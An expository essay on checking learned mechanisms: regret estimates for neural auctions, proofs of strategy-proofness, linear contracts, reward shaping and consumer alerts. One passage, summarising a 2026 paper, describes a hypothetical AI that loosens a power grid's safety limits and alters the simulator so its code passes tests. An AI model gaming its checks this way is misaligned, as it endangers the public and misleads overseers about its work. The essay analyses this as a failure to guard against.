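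In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson worked out how to sell a single item for the highest expected revenue when bidders' values are independent. The problem is much harder with several items. Even for two bidders and two items, nobody has derived the strategy-proof auction with the highest expected revenue, except in special cases.

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) introduced a way to search for good auctions by training a neural network called RegretNet. The network receives all the bids and returns each bidder's chance of winning each item and what each bidder pays. Its structure prevents it from selling an item twice or charging bidders more than they said their items were worth. Training adjusts the network to raise as much revenue as possible from simulated bidders who tell the truth.

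Without another constraint, it would learn to charge people almost everything they bid, and real bidders would respond by bidding less. Training therefore penalises regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting:

$$\text{regret}_i(v)=\max_{b}\,u_i(b,v_{-i})-u_i(v_i,v_{-i})$$

Here *v*ᵢ stands for bidder *i*'s true values, *v*₋ᵢ for everyone else's, *b* for any bid *i* could make, and *u*ᵢ for the true value of what *i* wins minus the payment. The bidder in the earlier auction example values an object at $40 and faces a best rival bid of $30. If winners pay their own bids, bidding truthfully earns this bidder nothing, while a bid of $31 earns $9 and a bid barely above $30 earns almost $10, so regret is just under $10. In a second-price auction, bidding truthfully earns $10 and no other bid earns more, so regret is zero. A mechanism is strategy-proof if regret is zero for every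 bidder and every set of values.

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), learned auctions can rediscover the best auction where theorists already know it, and they beat strong alternatives where theorists don't. But an overseer who approves one has a large set of numerical weights to read instead of a list of rules. Whether bidders will tell the truth depends on the regret, which is how much a bidder could gain by misreporting, so the overseer needs to know how reliable the reported regret is.

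### Looking for a lie that pays

Training estimates regret by searching for profitable false bids. It starts from random false bids and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that increases the bidder's gain. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* illustrates this with a well-trained auction and a bidder who values two items at 0.1 and 0.8. Ten random false bids all move to those values within about 50 steps.

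A search like this can prove that a profitable lie exists by finding one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The search improves each bid in small steps, so it can stop at a bid that is better than similar bids but much worse than a very different one. A warehouse worker who slowed down gradually could likewise miss a much better pace.

In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) compared the search with an exact method in small auctions. On average, the search found only about 60 to 80 per cent of the true regret. They also trained networks to sell two items to one bidder, a case where a strategy-proof auction can earn at most 0.55 on average. With truthful bids, their networks earned between 0.57 and 0.59. They could exceed the maximum only because they gave the bidder a reason to lie.

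Larger auctions can hide much more. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, rechecked several learned auctions, including these three for selling ten items to three bidders:

| Auction network | Regret its usual test reported | Regret the new search found |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

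RegretFormer's usual test started from a single random lie, while RegretNet's started from a thousand. Testing RegretFormer with another network's search settings, which included smaller steps, raised its figure to 0.144. RegretFormer also had the highest reported revenue of the three networks, 6.18 against about 5.5 for the others. Someone choosing among them on their reported results could therefore easily have picked the one that bidders had most reason to lie to.

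The search by You and colleagues first looks for the best lie about each item separately, then uses those lies as starting points. The best single-item lie also gives a minimum for the true regret, since a bidder can always lie about one item and be honest about the rest. ALGnet's reported regret was below that minimum, so its search must have missed lies about a single item. In an auction with five bidders and ten items, the new search took 1.2 hours to reach about the same figure that an intensive version of the old search reached in 217 hours. The new search can also miss lies, so even 0.3658 may be too low.

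### How hard is the check?

Trying every possible lie quickly becomes impossible. If a bidder can name 1,000 different values for each of ten items, there are 10³⁰ possible bids to try against each set of rival bids.

A cleverer method might avoid trying them all, but *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2021) identifies a general obstacle. The paper considers two ways of presenting a mechanism to whoever checks it. The first is a table that lists the outcome for every combination of reports. The time a computer needs to check the table grows reasonably slowly with its length, but the table for three bidders and ten items would have 10⁹⁰ rows. The second is a circuit, in effect a short program that computes the outcome. Deciding whether a circuit is strategy-proof is co-NP-complete. If a profitable lie exists, anyone who finds it can demonstrate it quickly,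 but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exists. The same results hold for obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter requirement. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2024) adapts that requirement to participants who plan only a few moves ahead.

These are worst-case results. The second-price auction is also a short program, and a few lines of argument show that it is strategy-proof. The difficulty is greatest for mechanisms that lack the structure that makes such a short proof possible, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce that structure.

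If a mechanism isn't strategy-proof, the overseer has to predict how bidders will respond to one another. Even checking a prediction takes work. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (2018) explains that the checker must show that bidders would have almost nothing to gain from departing from their predicted bids, whichever of infinitely many possible values they place on the goods. Its method divides these values into intervals and proves a limit on the gain for each one. When an agent also has to plan a series of actions, the hardness results of Littman and colleagues for planning problems apply as well.

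Designing a mechanism can be easier than overseeing it. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) prove that when participants can't pay each other, finding the best mechanism is NP-complete if it must be deterministic, but tractable if it may use lotteries. By the designer's own measure, the best mechanism with lotteries is never worse than the best one without them, and is sometimes better. But an overseer would probably find a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes harder to follow than one that picks a single outcome.

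### Proofs for learned auctions

Some learned auctions do come with proofs. Curry and colleagues produced theirs by translating the network into an integer program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. They first replaced some parts of RegretNet so that every unit computed a function made of straight-line pieces, which makes the translation exact. A solver can then find the most profitable lie a bidder could tell, not just the best one nearby.

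Each such proof covers one bidder and one set of true values. With three bidders and three items, a proof took 72 seconds on average. Regret was usually below 1 per cent of the most a bidder could gain from the auction, but for a few sets of values it was around 5 per cent. Checking 1,000 random sets gives a good estimate of average regret but can easily miss rare cases. Even if none of the 1,000 showed a serious problem, up to about 0.3 per cent of all sets could still have one, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

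*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) avoids the search by making the auction strategy-proof from the start. For each bidder, its network uses the other bidders' bids to set a menu of bundles and prices, and the bidder receives the option that is best according to their own bid. Lying can't change the menu, so it can't get the bidder a better option. The same fact helped people in Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment see that they should rank prizes honestly.

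Two bidders may choose the same item, so after training, GemNet raises some prices to ensure that this never happens. It checks the menus at a grid of possible values and adds a safety margin large enough to cover the values in between. Wang and colleagues tested the method on auctions with up to 8 bidders and 10 items, where it earned slightly less than the revenue reported for RegretNet.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) describes how to check a trained network for every possible bid at once in single-item auctions. The bidders' values are related, as when a high value for one suggests a high value for another. With three or more such bidders, even getting close to the best auction is NP-hard. A single-item auction is strategy-proof if a winner would still win after raising her bid and pays the lowest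 bid that would have won. An integer program searches for a winner who would lose by bidding more. If it finds one, the researchers can train the network on that example, start again, or raise the price at the time of the auction to remove the problem.

This works only with very small networks, but Guo and colleagues' auctions lost little revenue. With two bidders, they earned on average 0.26 per cent less than an upper limit for any strategy-proof auction. With five bidders, the gap was 0.87 per cent. When the researchers forced RegretNet to be exactly strategy-proof, the gap for two bidders was 2.7 per cent, and older auctions designed by hand sometimes did better.

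Guo and colleagues also suggest that overseers could check any mechanism by training a small network to imitate it and then verifying the network. But when they trained networks to imitate a rule that usually wasn't strategy-proof, the networks were often strategy-proof because they were too small to copy the rule's faults. A proof that such a network was strategy-proof would have falsely reassured overseers about the original rule.

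A revenue ceiling can also show that an auction is flawed without anyone finding a profitable lie. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, calculate a ceiling on the revenue of any strategy-proof auction for a given set of bidders and items. For two bidders and two items with evenly distributed values, the ceiling is 0.892. The RegretNet auction they tested had a reported revenue of 0.908 and a regret of only 0.001. Because that revenue is above the ceiling, it must have depended on bidders not lying when they had a reason to. GemNet earned 0.876, within 1.8 per cent of the ceiling.

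Revenue below the ceiling proves much less. With three bidders, RegretNet's reported revenue was 1.111, below the ceiling of 1.120, although its estimated regret was higher than before. The result also doesn't show that every RegretNet is flawed. For the one that You and colleagues tested with two bidders and two items, reported revenue was 0.878, and their stronger search found no more regret than the usual test had.

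| Method | What it proves | Sizes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Curry and colleagues | The most one bidder can gain by lying at one set of values | Up to 3 bidders and 3 items |
| Wang and colleagues | No bidder can ever gain by lying | Up to 8 bidders and 10 items |
| Guo and colleagues | No bidder can ever gain by lying | 2 to 5 bidders, 1 item in the main tests |
| Jiang and colleagues | The most that any strategy-proof auction can earn | Up to 8 bidders and 2 items if each value can be only high or low, up to 3 bidders and 2 items if values vary continuously |

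As of late 2026, an overseer can demand proof that bidders have no reason to lie if the auction is small or was designed to make such proof possible. There is no comparable guarantee for a large network that has already been trained. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to audit such networks by breaking their internal activity into 512 features. They have a language model describe what each feature represents, then test whether strengthening it changes revenue or payments as the description implies. This may help explain why an auction produced a strange result. But to measure how a feature affects the incentive to lie, they again search for profitable lies, so the audit can miss any that the search doesn't find.

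Even a complete proof covers only bidders who act alone, because regret measures what one bidder can gain while everyone else's bids stay the same. Suppose three people in a second-price auction value the object at $40, $30 and $10. If they all bid honestly, the first wins and pays $30. If the second agrees to stay out, the first pays $10, and the two can share the $20 saved. An auction with zero regret can still reward collusion, which may be easier to arrange if one company runs several of the bidding agents.

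### Learned taxes and sharing rules

Proofs of this kind are harder to produce for taxes, because people respond by changing how much they earn and when, not just by misreporting. Designers can instead let simulated workers adapt to a tax and observe the results. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a small simulated economy whose workers gathered materials, traded and built houses. The workers learned to earn more while a second learning system adjusted the tax rates on different levels of income. In the simulation, the learned taxes balanced equality and productivity better than several standard ones, including rates from an established economic formula.

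The workers also found ways to pay less. Some alternated between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next, which saves money when the rate falls at higher incomes. If the tax is 50 per cent on the first $100 earned each year and 20 per cent above that, someone who earns $100 in each of two years pays $100 altogether, but someone who earns $200 in one year and nothing in the other pays $70. Larkin's salespeople moved their deals between quarters for much the same reason. Because the simulated workers could adapt, the designers saw this before anyone had to pay the tax. However, a simulation can reveal only the tricks that its rules allow, and real taxpayers can hire accountants to find others.

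In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested a learned rule on people. Players started with unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. The researchers first trained simulated players to behave like people, then trained a system to find a rule that those players would vote for. The rule it found partly made up for the unequal starting amounts and gave little to players who contributed little. Most of the real players preferred it to alternatives designed by people.

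The simulated players were evidently realistic enough to predict the vote. But they were trained on data from people playing under other rules, so they couldn't show what people would do after months of looking for weaknesses in the new rules.

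## Do simpler schemes help, and what do they cost?

An overseer who can't check a complicated scheme can look for one whose consequences are easier to work out, though shorter rules don't always make this easier. In British Columbia, a flat electricity rate would have saved slightly more power than the two-step tariff did. But in the warehouse workers' experiment, the simple bonus plan made it easier for participants to see that working slowly paid, and Northern Ireland's single subsidy rate gave a stronger reason to waste heat than Britain's two rates did. Simplicity is more useful when it lets the overseer rule out bad results without having to imagine everything the agent might do.

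### A fixed share of the output

Suppose a client hires an agent and knows one method it could use, which reliably produces 100 units of output, worth $1 each to her, and costs the agent $25. The agent may know other methods. She offers the agent a fixed share of whatever it produces. Economists call this a linear contract, because a graph of pay against output is a straight line.

Let *a* be the agent's share and *U* the profit it is sure of if it uses the method the client knows. Let *Y* be the expected output of whatever the agent actually does, and *c* its cost. The agent won't settle for less than *U*, so

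$$aY-c\ge U$$

Costs can't be negative, so *aY* is also at least *U*, which means

$$Y\ge\frac{U}{a}$$

The client keeps the rest of the output, and therefore gets

$$(1-a)\,Y\ge\frac{(1-a)\,U}{a}$$

With a half share, the agent earns $50 − $25 = $25 from the known method, and the client gets $50. If the agent discovers a free method that produces 51 units, it will switch because it then earns $25.50, and the client's income will fall to $25.50. No hidden method can reduce her income below 0.5 × $25 / 0.5 = $25.

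A half share also gives the best guarantee in this example. A 30 per cent share guarantees the client only $11.67 and a 70 per cent share $19.29. If she knew that the agent had no other method, she could offer just over 25 per cent and keep almost $75. Protecting herself with a half share therefore costs her nearly $25 if the agent turns out to have no other method.

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), Carroll proved that no contract gives the client a better guarantee than the best linear one. The theorem assumes that both sides care only about expected money, that the client can't fine the agent, that output is never negative, and that at least one known method produces more than it costs. It also assumes that an indifferent agent does what suits the client.

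Other contracts, such as a bonus for reaching a target, can lead the agent to choose a method that is worse for the client. If the client pays $50 for any output of at least 80 units, the known method still earns the agent $25. But a free method that produces 80 units 51 per cent of the time, and otherwise nothing, earns the agent $25.50 and leaves the client only $15.30. Under the half share, the free method would earn the agent $20.40, so the agent would stay with the known one. Some other contracts match the linear guarantee, including a $50 bonus for producing at least 100 units, but none can beat it.

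The contract guarantees the client a minimum income, but she can still lose when the agent discovers a new action. The free method that produced 51 units helped the agent and nearly halved the client's income. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) therefore goes too far when it explains the result by saying that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the client. According to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), Carroll sees the main contribution as a formal account of why linear contracts are robust, and doesn't insist on a literal reading of the model.

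The guarantee also requires output to be what the client values. Suppose she pays the agent half of all invoiced sales, and it finds customers who will sign an order and later cancel it. If it books $60 of these orders at no cost, the client pays it $30 and gets nothing. The inequalities still hold, but they only guarantee her a minimum amount of invoiced sales. They fail if someone else pays the agent. For example, a competitor who offers it $30 to produce nothing in effect gives idleness a negative cost.

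### What a straight line gives up

In Dütting and colleagues' earlier example, the contractor can produce a middling outcome worth 1 to the client or a good one worth 7. The client nets about 3.5 by paying just over 3 for the good outcome and nothing otherwise. Dütting and colleagues show that the best linear contract nets her only 3, whether she offers a quarter share to get moderate effort or a half share to get full effort.

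But the 3.5 depends on her knowing the exact probabilities. Suppose moderate effort still produces an average value of 4 and full effort 6, but work that falls short of the good outcome is now worthless instead of middling. Moderate effort then succeeds four times in seven and full effort six times in seven. With the bonus for good outcomes, moderate effort leaves the contractor 0.72 after costs and full effort only 0.58, so the contractor chooses moderate effort and the client nets about 2.3. Nothing changes under the half share, because the contractor's expected pay depends only on the average value.

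Dütting and colleagues describe a general version of this result. If the client knows what each action costs and what it produces on average, but not how the outcomes vary, no contract has a better worst case than the best linear one. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) studies a similar client, who knows the average outcome of each level of effort but not the full range of outcomes.

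The loss from using a linear contract can be much larger than in the contractor's case. With *n* possible actions, the best contract can earn the client up to *n* times as much as the best linear one. Only extreme cases reach this limit, because the costs and values of the actions have to grow exponentially from one action to the next. Dütting and colleagues conclude that linear contracts do well unless there are many actions and both costs and values vary enormously.

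A client who doesn't know the right terms can also learn a good share by trial and error more easily than a good list of payments. If she offers a share one percentage point above the best one, she loses only about 1 per cent of the output, whereas small changes to a list of payments can make the agent behave differently. The theorems that Dütting and colleagues survey imply that halving her average loss per trial takes at most about eight times as many trials with a share, but can take about 4,000 times as many in the worst case with separate payments for ten outcomes.

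Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove that a client who cares only about the worst case can improve her guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large margin, by choosing at random between linear contracts instead of offering one fixed share. In the example with 100 units of output, she could toss a coin between a 40 and a 50 per cent share and tell the agent the result before it starts. That raises her guarantee from $25 to $27.50. The worst hidden option is now a free method that produces about 50 units, which leaves her $30 with the lower share and $25 with the higher. However, the scheme is slightly more complicated to explain, and the agent's pay depends partly on luck.

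### Auctions with an obvious best move

A strategy-proof mechanism can still confuse participants, as the second-price auction does. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if, compared with any alternative, its worst possible result from the point where the two first differ is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant for every participant.

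Suppose the earlier bidder, who values an object at $40, enters an ascending auction. The price rises step by step, and the last bidder left wins at the current price.

| Choice | Worst result of bidding honestly | Best result of departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending auction, price now $30 | Stay in until $40: gain nothing | Quit now: gain nothing |
| Ascending auction, price now $41 | Quit now: gain nothing | Stay in: lose money or gain nothing |
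| Sealed second-price auction | Bid $40: gain nothing | Bid $50: gain up to $40 |

The sealed auction fails the test even though bidding $50 never helps. If rivals bid so little that a $50 bid would gain the bidder $40, a $40 bid would gain just as much. But to see this, the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who can't make such comparisons can recognise it as best.

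Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Half of the groups played ten rounds of an ascending auction, and the other half played ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version of its auction, in which the winner also paid a random surcharge of up to $3. In a final game, players either took turns picking a cash prize, which is obviously strategy-proof, or submitted a ranked list of the prizes, which is strategy-proof but not obviously so.

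| | Obviously strategy-proof version | Strategy-proof version |
|---|---|---|
| Average price error, rounds 1–5 | $3.19 | $8.04 |
| Average price error, rounds 6–10 | $1.77 | $4.99 |
| With surcharge, rounds 1–5 | $1.83 | $3.99 |
| With surcharge, rounds 6–10 | $1.29 | $3.69 |
| Prize games that ended with the wrong allocation | 7% | 36% |

The errors in the sealed auction were large compared with the profit of about $4 that a winner could expect if everyone bid correctly. Higher stakes didn't help much. When Li ran the prize game once, with 404 new participants and prizes of up to $15, prizes were misallocated in 8 per cent of games where participants took turns and 40 per cent of games where they submitted lists.

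But the auctions differed in more than obviousness. Unlike sealed bidders, bidders in the standard ascending auction could see how many rivals were still in. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Li mentions a later experiment in which people bid more honestly in second-price auctions when the presentation made the link to an ascending auction clear. Part of the improvement may therefore be possible without changing the mechanism.

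An obvious best move also helps the overseer, because it makes participants' behaviour easier to predict. It gives some protection against collusion too, since no group of participants in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can all gain by misreporting together unless they pay each other. An ascending auction wouldn't prevent the earlier deal, in which one bidder stayed out and two bidders shared the $20 saved, because that deal involved such a payment.

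### What obviousness rules out

Some useful procedures have no obviously strategy-proof version. One is Top Trading Cycles, a standard way for people to swap things they own, such as houses, so that no group could do better by trading among themselves. It is strategy-proof, but Li proves that no version of it is obviously strategy-proof with three or more people. For auctions of several objects, Li reports that some obviously strategy-proof mechanism achieves at least half of the greatest possible expected welfare if the objects are substitutes and bidders' values are independent.

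Simplifying a mechanism further can lose much more welfare. Ferraioli and Ventre studied participants who can plan only a few of their own moves. Suppose that each participant has one of ten possible values, and the mechanism has to choose a set of winners in a class of problems that a simple step-by-step elimination can solve perfectly. A suitable mechanism always finds the best outcome if participants plan three moves ahead, but if they plan only two, there are cases in which no such mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best outcome's welfare. Simplifying the mechanism by that one step could therefore lose nearly all the welfare.

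Li considers obvious strategy-proofness too demanding when the participants are expert strategists and a trusted third party will thoroughly audit the mechanism. Many AI bidders may be expert strategists. But Ferraioli and Ventre point out that software can bid badly because its programmer misunderstood the incentives, so an obvious best move may help the people who build bidding agents even if the agents don't need one.

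Designers can also simplify a mechanism by restricting what participants may say. Suppose one bidder values a pair of shoes at $10 and a single shoe at nothing, while a second bidder values the left shoe at $4 and a third values the right shoe at $4. If the auction accepts only bids on single shoes and everyone bids honestly, the first bidder bids nothing, the other two win, and the total value is $8 instead of $10. The first bidder could try to win both shoes by bidding $5 on each, but would risk winning only one, which is useless to them.

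*Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (Dütting, Fischer and Parkes, 2011) gives an example in which restricting bids helps. When advertisers can bid separately for each position on a search page, they can settle into a pattern where each bids for a different position and nobody pays anything. That pattern disappears if each advertiser submits a single bid, which the auction scales to the expected clicks in each position. Both the original pattern and the simplified auction's good outcomes depend on advertisers knowing one another's values.

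### Adding hints without changing the goal

A simple reward can be hard to learn from if the agent rarely earns it. Improvised bonuses can help, but they often changed the optimal policy in the grid experiment. Ng, Harada and Russell had already described a safer way to add them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can reflect how promising the situation looks. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

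$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over *T* steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero when the task ends, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the agent started, so the optimal policy stays the same.

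Suppose the water in the grid has a potential of 1, everywhere else has 0, and γ = 0.9. The agent receives 0.9 for reaching the water, loses 0.1 for each step it stays, and loses 1 when it leaves. If it arrives, stays for one step and leaves, the discounted total is 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0. This scheme encourages the agent to reach the water but doesn't let it gain by standing there, as it could under the flawed reward that gave 0.5 for every step.

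Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that adding terms of this form and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number are the only kinds of change guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. An overseer can therefore ignore such added terms, however many there are, and examine only the original reward, so a long reward function can be as easy to understand as a short one if most of it cancels.

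The method preserves the faults of the original reward, and it doesn't ensure that training will find the optimal policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses that lack the method's guarantee. Studies of the safer method have reported faster learning, but mostly on small problems.

### Rewards with few terms

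Another approach is to keep the reward short. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* uses weighted sums of a few outcomes. In its example about driving, the designer starts with instructions such as "avoid traffic" and "avoid tolls", asks why each matters, and arrives at saving time and money. The reward then uses trip time and trip cost instead of a longer list of rules about routes.

People set the weights by choosing between hypothetical trips. Suppose avoiding an hour's delay is worth between $0 and $64 to a passenger. The designer asks whether the passenger would pay $32 to save an hour, then halves the remaining range with each further question. Six consistent answers narrow the range to $1. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

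The result is a short list of prices that an overseer can check against common sense. But fixed prices don't adjust to circumstances. Ten minutes may matter much more to someone about to miss a flight, and the designer would have to think of that case and add a term for it.

The framework also allows designers to replace an outcome with its causes when these are easier to measure or can be observed during training. This could bring back the mistake the framework is meant to prevent. In the grid, drinking is one of the causes of being fed, so rewarding it could lead an agent to stay at the water. The framework requires a replacement to account for all of an outcome's causes, but the right weights for those causes may differ between maps.

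Even a list of two or three terms can contain a bad proxy. The framework's suggested measure for minimising collisions is the car's peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes). A violent crash would score badly on that measure, but so would an emergency stop that saved a pedestrian. Hitting the pedestrian might slow a heavy car less abruptly than braking would, so the term could reward the wrong choice even though it is easy to read and compute. The framework is a theoretical proposal and includes no experiments on how often designers would notice such a problem.

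### When only one task counts

A simple scheme can also go wrong by leaving out some of the agent's tasks. When an agent has several tasks and the scheme pays for only one, the agent shifts effort to that task from the others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991.

A hypothetical caretaker works eight hours a day for a fixed wage. Each hour of repairs is worth $30 to the building's owner, and each of the first four hours of safety inspections is worth $50. The caretaker likes both tasks equally and divides the day as the owner asks, four hours to each, which produces $320 of value. The owner can count repairs but not careful inspections, and adds a bonus of $1 for each hour of repairs. The caretaker now spends all day on repairs, which produces $240 of value, so the owner loses $80 of value in addition to paying the $8 bonus.

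Removing the bonus would make the scheme simpler and better. But this works only because the caretaker is willing to do inspections without extra pay. A reinforcement-learning system trained from scratch has no such willingness, so its designer can't leave inspections out of the reward and expect them to happen. A language model that has learned from human examples may start with useful habits, but further training on one measurable quality can weaken them.

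The owner could instead try to measure inspections as well. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* suggests using enough different proxies that an agent can satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the designer wants. Each added proxy covers something the others miss but makes it harder to see how they all interact. Carroll's client doesn't face this tradeoff, because she can give the agent a share of everything she values.

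### Fixed objectives and more capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that adding a few more terms to a reward won't be enough when the agent is very capable. In one example, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages occur because safety systems shut equipment down, so the AI loosens the safety limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks, but a capable AI might find others.

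Their theorem compares two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the world or people's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. An agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward would probably do much worse, because it would rearrange the world for a purpose unrelated to anyone's wishes. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a chosen threshold *V* between these two baselines. To stay above the threshold, the written reward *r̂* must contain a minimum number of bits of information about the true one, *r*\*:

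$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

Here ε is the expected true value of maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half the standard deviation of that value. A capable agent can aim for any particular outcome, and *p* is its chance of success for the most attainable one, averaged over the environments it might face. The main assumptions are:

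- The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that earns the most expected reward.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
- What people value is independent of what the agent can bring about.

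If the threshold is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is a lot for a person to write but less than a typical photograph contains. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger number for their coding agent. They reason that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first was unreachable. But picking out an acceptable outcome can take much less information than describing one in full. The theorem's lower bound reaches terabytes only if acceptable outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

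The third assumption is also unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike a similar one. A second theorem instead assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, within which all outcomes are equally good. Then *p* becomes the chance of reaching the group that is easiest to reach. If one group consisted of all the futures in which the grid runs much as it did last year, a capable agent could nearly always reach it. With the other numbers unchanged, the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to about two bits, and the theorem would no longer rule out a short reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that groups are unlikely to be much easier to reach than single outcomes, but their calculation assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. The case for short rewards therefore depends largely on whether people can describe a broad,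 safe group of outcomes that the agent can always reach.

A third theorem is more encouraging about simple rewards. However little information a reward may contain, some reward of that size, combined with some limit on how hard the agent pursues it, does better than the uninformed agent. This holds as long as the uninformed agent's best options can turn out to differ in value. Developers already impose such limits when they stop training early or penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version. The theorem doesn't specify the right limit, and any limit also restricts the good the agent can do.

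The theorems don't cover a reward that people keep correcting while the agent works, or one that scores actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. They also don't settle what happens when developers train a model and then deploy it without further learning, as with many current AI systems, because such a model may not be maximising any reward.

### Broad aims and specific rules

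Developers can also simplify written guidelines by stating broad aims and leaving out detailed rules. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included broad objectives as well as specific rules and defaults. The objectives alone would have been shorter but would have taken more judgement to apply.

Guidelines of this kind describe how models should behave but don't assign rewards, so they don't test whether simpler reward design helps. They do show how having fewer rules can make compliance harder to check. An auditor can check a rule against long answers by counting words, but two auditors may disagree about whether a blunt reply to a grieving user is helpful. Anyone who trains a model to be helpful still has to decide which replies should score higher. The guidelines can therefore get shorter while the reward that implements them, which fewer people get to see, stays just as complicated.

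## Do disclosure, previews and audits help overseers see the consequences?

Northern Ireland's officials had the rules of their heat subsidy but did not see that those rules paid people to heat empty sheds. Publishing a rule is easier than showing its consequences, because somebody has to work out or test what people will do. Much of the evidence on whether showing consequences helps comes from consumers, who only need to know their own best choice, not predict other people's.

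### Telling people where they stand

American mobile phone plans used to include a monthly allowance of minutes and charge extra once a customer passed it. Many customers lost count and found out from the bill. Under pressure from the Federal Communications Commission, phone companies began to alert customers who had used up their allowance. Customers who get the alert know that more minutes will be charged extra, although it doesn't explain the tariff.

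Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, used cellphone bills from 2002 to 2004 to simulate the effect of alerting customers when they had used up their included minutes. Customers were not keeping track of their use, so the alerts would have given them new information. But once the companies in the simulation changed their prices in response, the average customer was $33 a year worse off. Extra minutes became cheaper, but fixed fees rose and plans included fewer minutes.

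The customers' main problem was that they underestimated how much their calling would vary from month to month. This overconfidence cost them $76 a year. Grubb and Osborne estimate that without it the alerts would have had almost no effect. A mid-month alert comes too late to correct a misjudgement the customer made when choosing the plan.

Chen, Jiang and Syed Shah reach the opposite conclusion with a different model. They estimate that rules against surprise bills would benefit customers and phone companies by a total of $307 million a month, because more people would take up mobile phones. Both results come from simulations. In *Selected Articles on Regulation and Cellular Phone Bill Shock* (2015), Grubb explains that alerts can in theory help or harm consumers, depending on how well they understand their own habits, how much they differ from one another and how strongly firms compete.

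In *Sending Out an SMS*, Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report experiments in which British banks automatically enrolled customers in text alerts about overdrafts. Alerts sent just in time to avoid a charge reduced charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17 to 19 per cent. Adding an earlier warning made no statistically significant difference. More than half of the overdrafts before the experiments had been avoidable, because the customers had cheaper money available.

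Automatic enrolment mattered because only 3 to 8 per cent of customers had signed up for alerts by early 2015, according to the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. *Sending out an SMS*, an earlier report for the regulator by Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues, found that with alerts, customers who rarely paid charges avoided up to half of them, while heavy users still paid most of theirs. These experiments measured what customers did while the banks' prices stayed the same, so they can't rule out the kind of price rise that Grubb and Osborne predicted for phones.

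### Teaching households their marginal price

Ito found that Californian households responded to their average electricity price, but this may only be because nobody had told them their marginal price. Kahn and Wolak (2013) tested this with customers of two Californian utilities in *Using Information to Improve the Effectiveness of Nonlinear Pricing*. They invited randomly chosen households to take a 30-minute online course, offering most of them a gift card worth $10 to $50, and about 2,000 households completed it.

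The course covered both the tariff rule and its consequences for each household. It showed the household's tariff as a staircase, with the household's typical monthly use marked on it. A slider let people see how the bill would change if they used more or less. The course then asked which appliances they owned and calculated how using each one more or less would change the bill.

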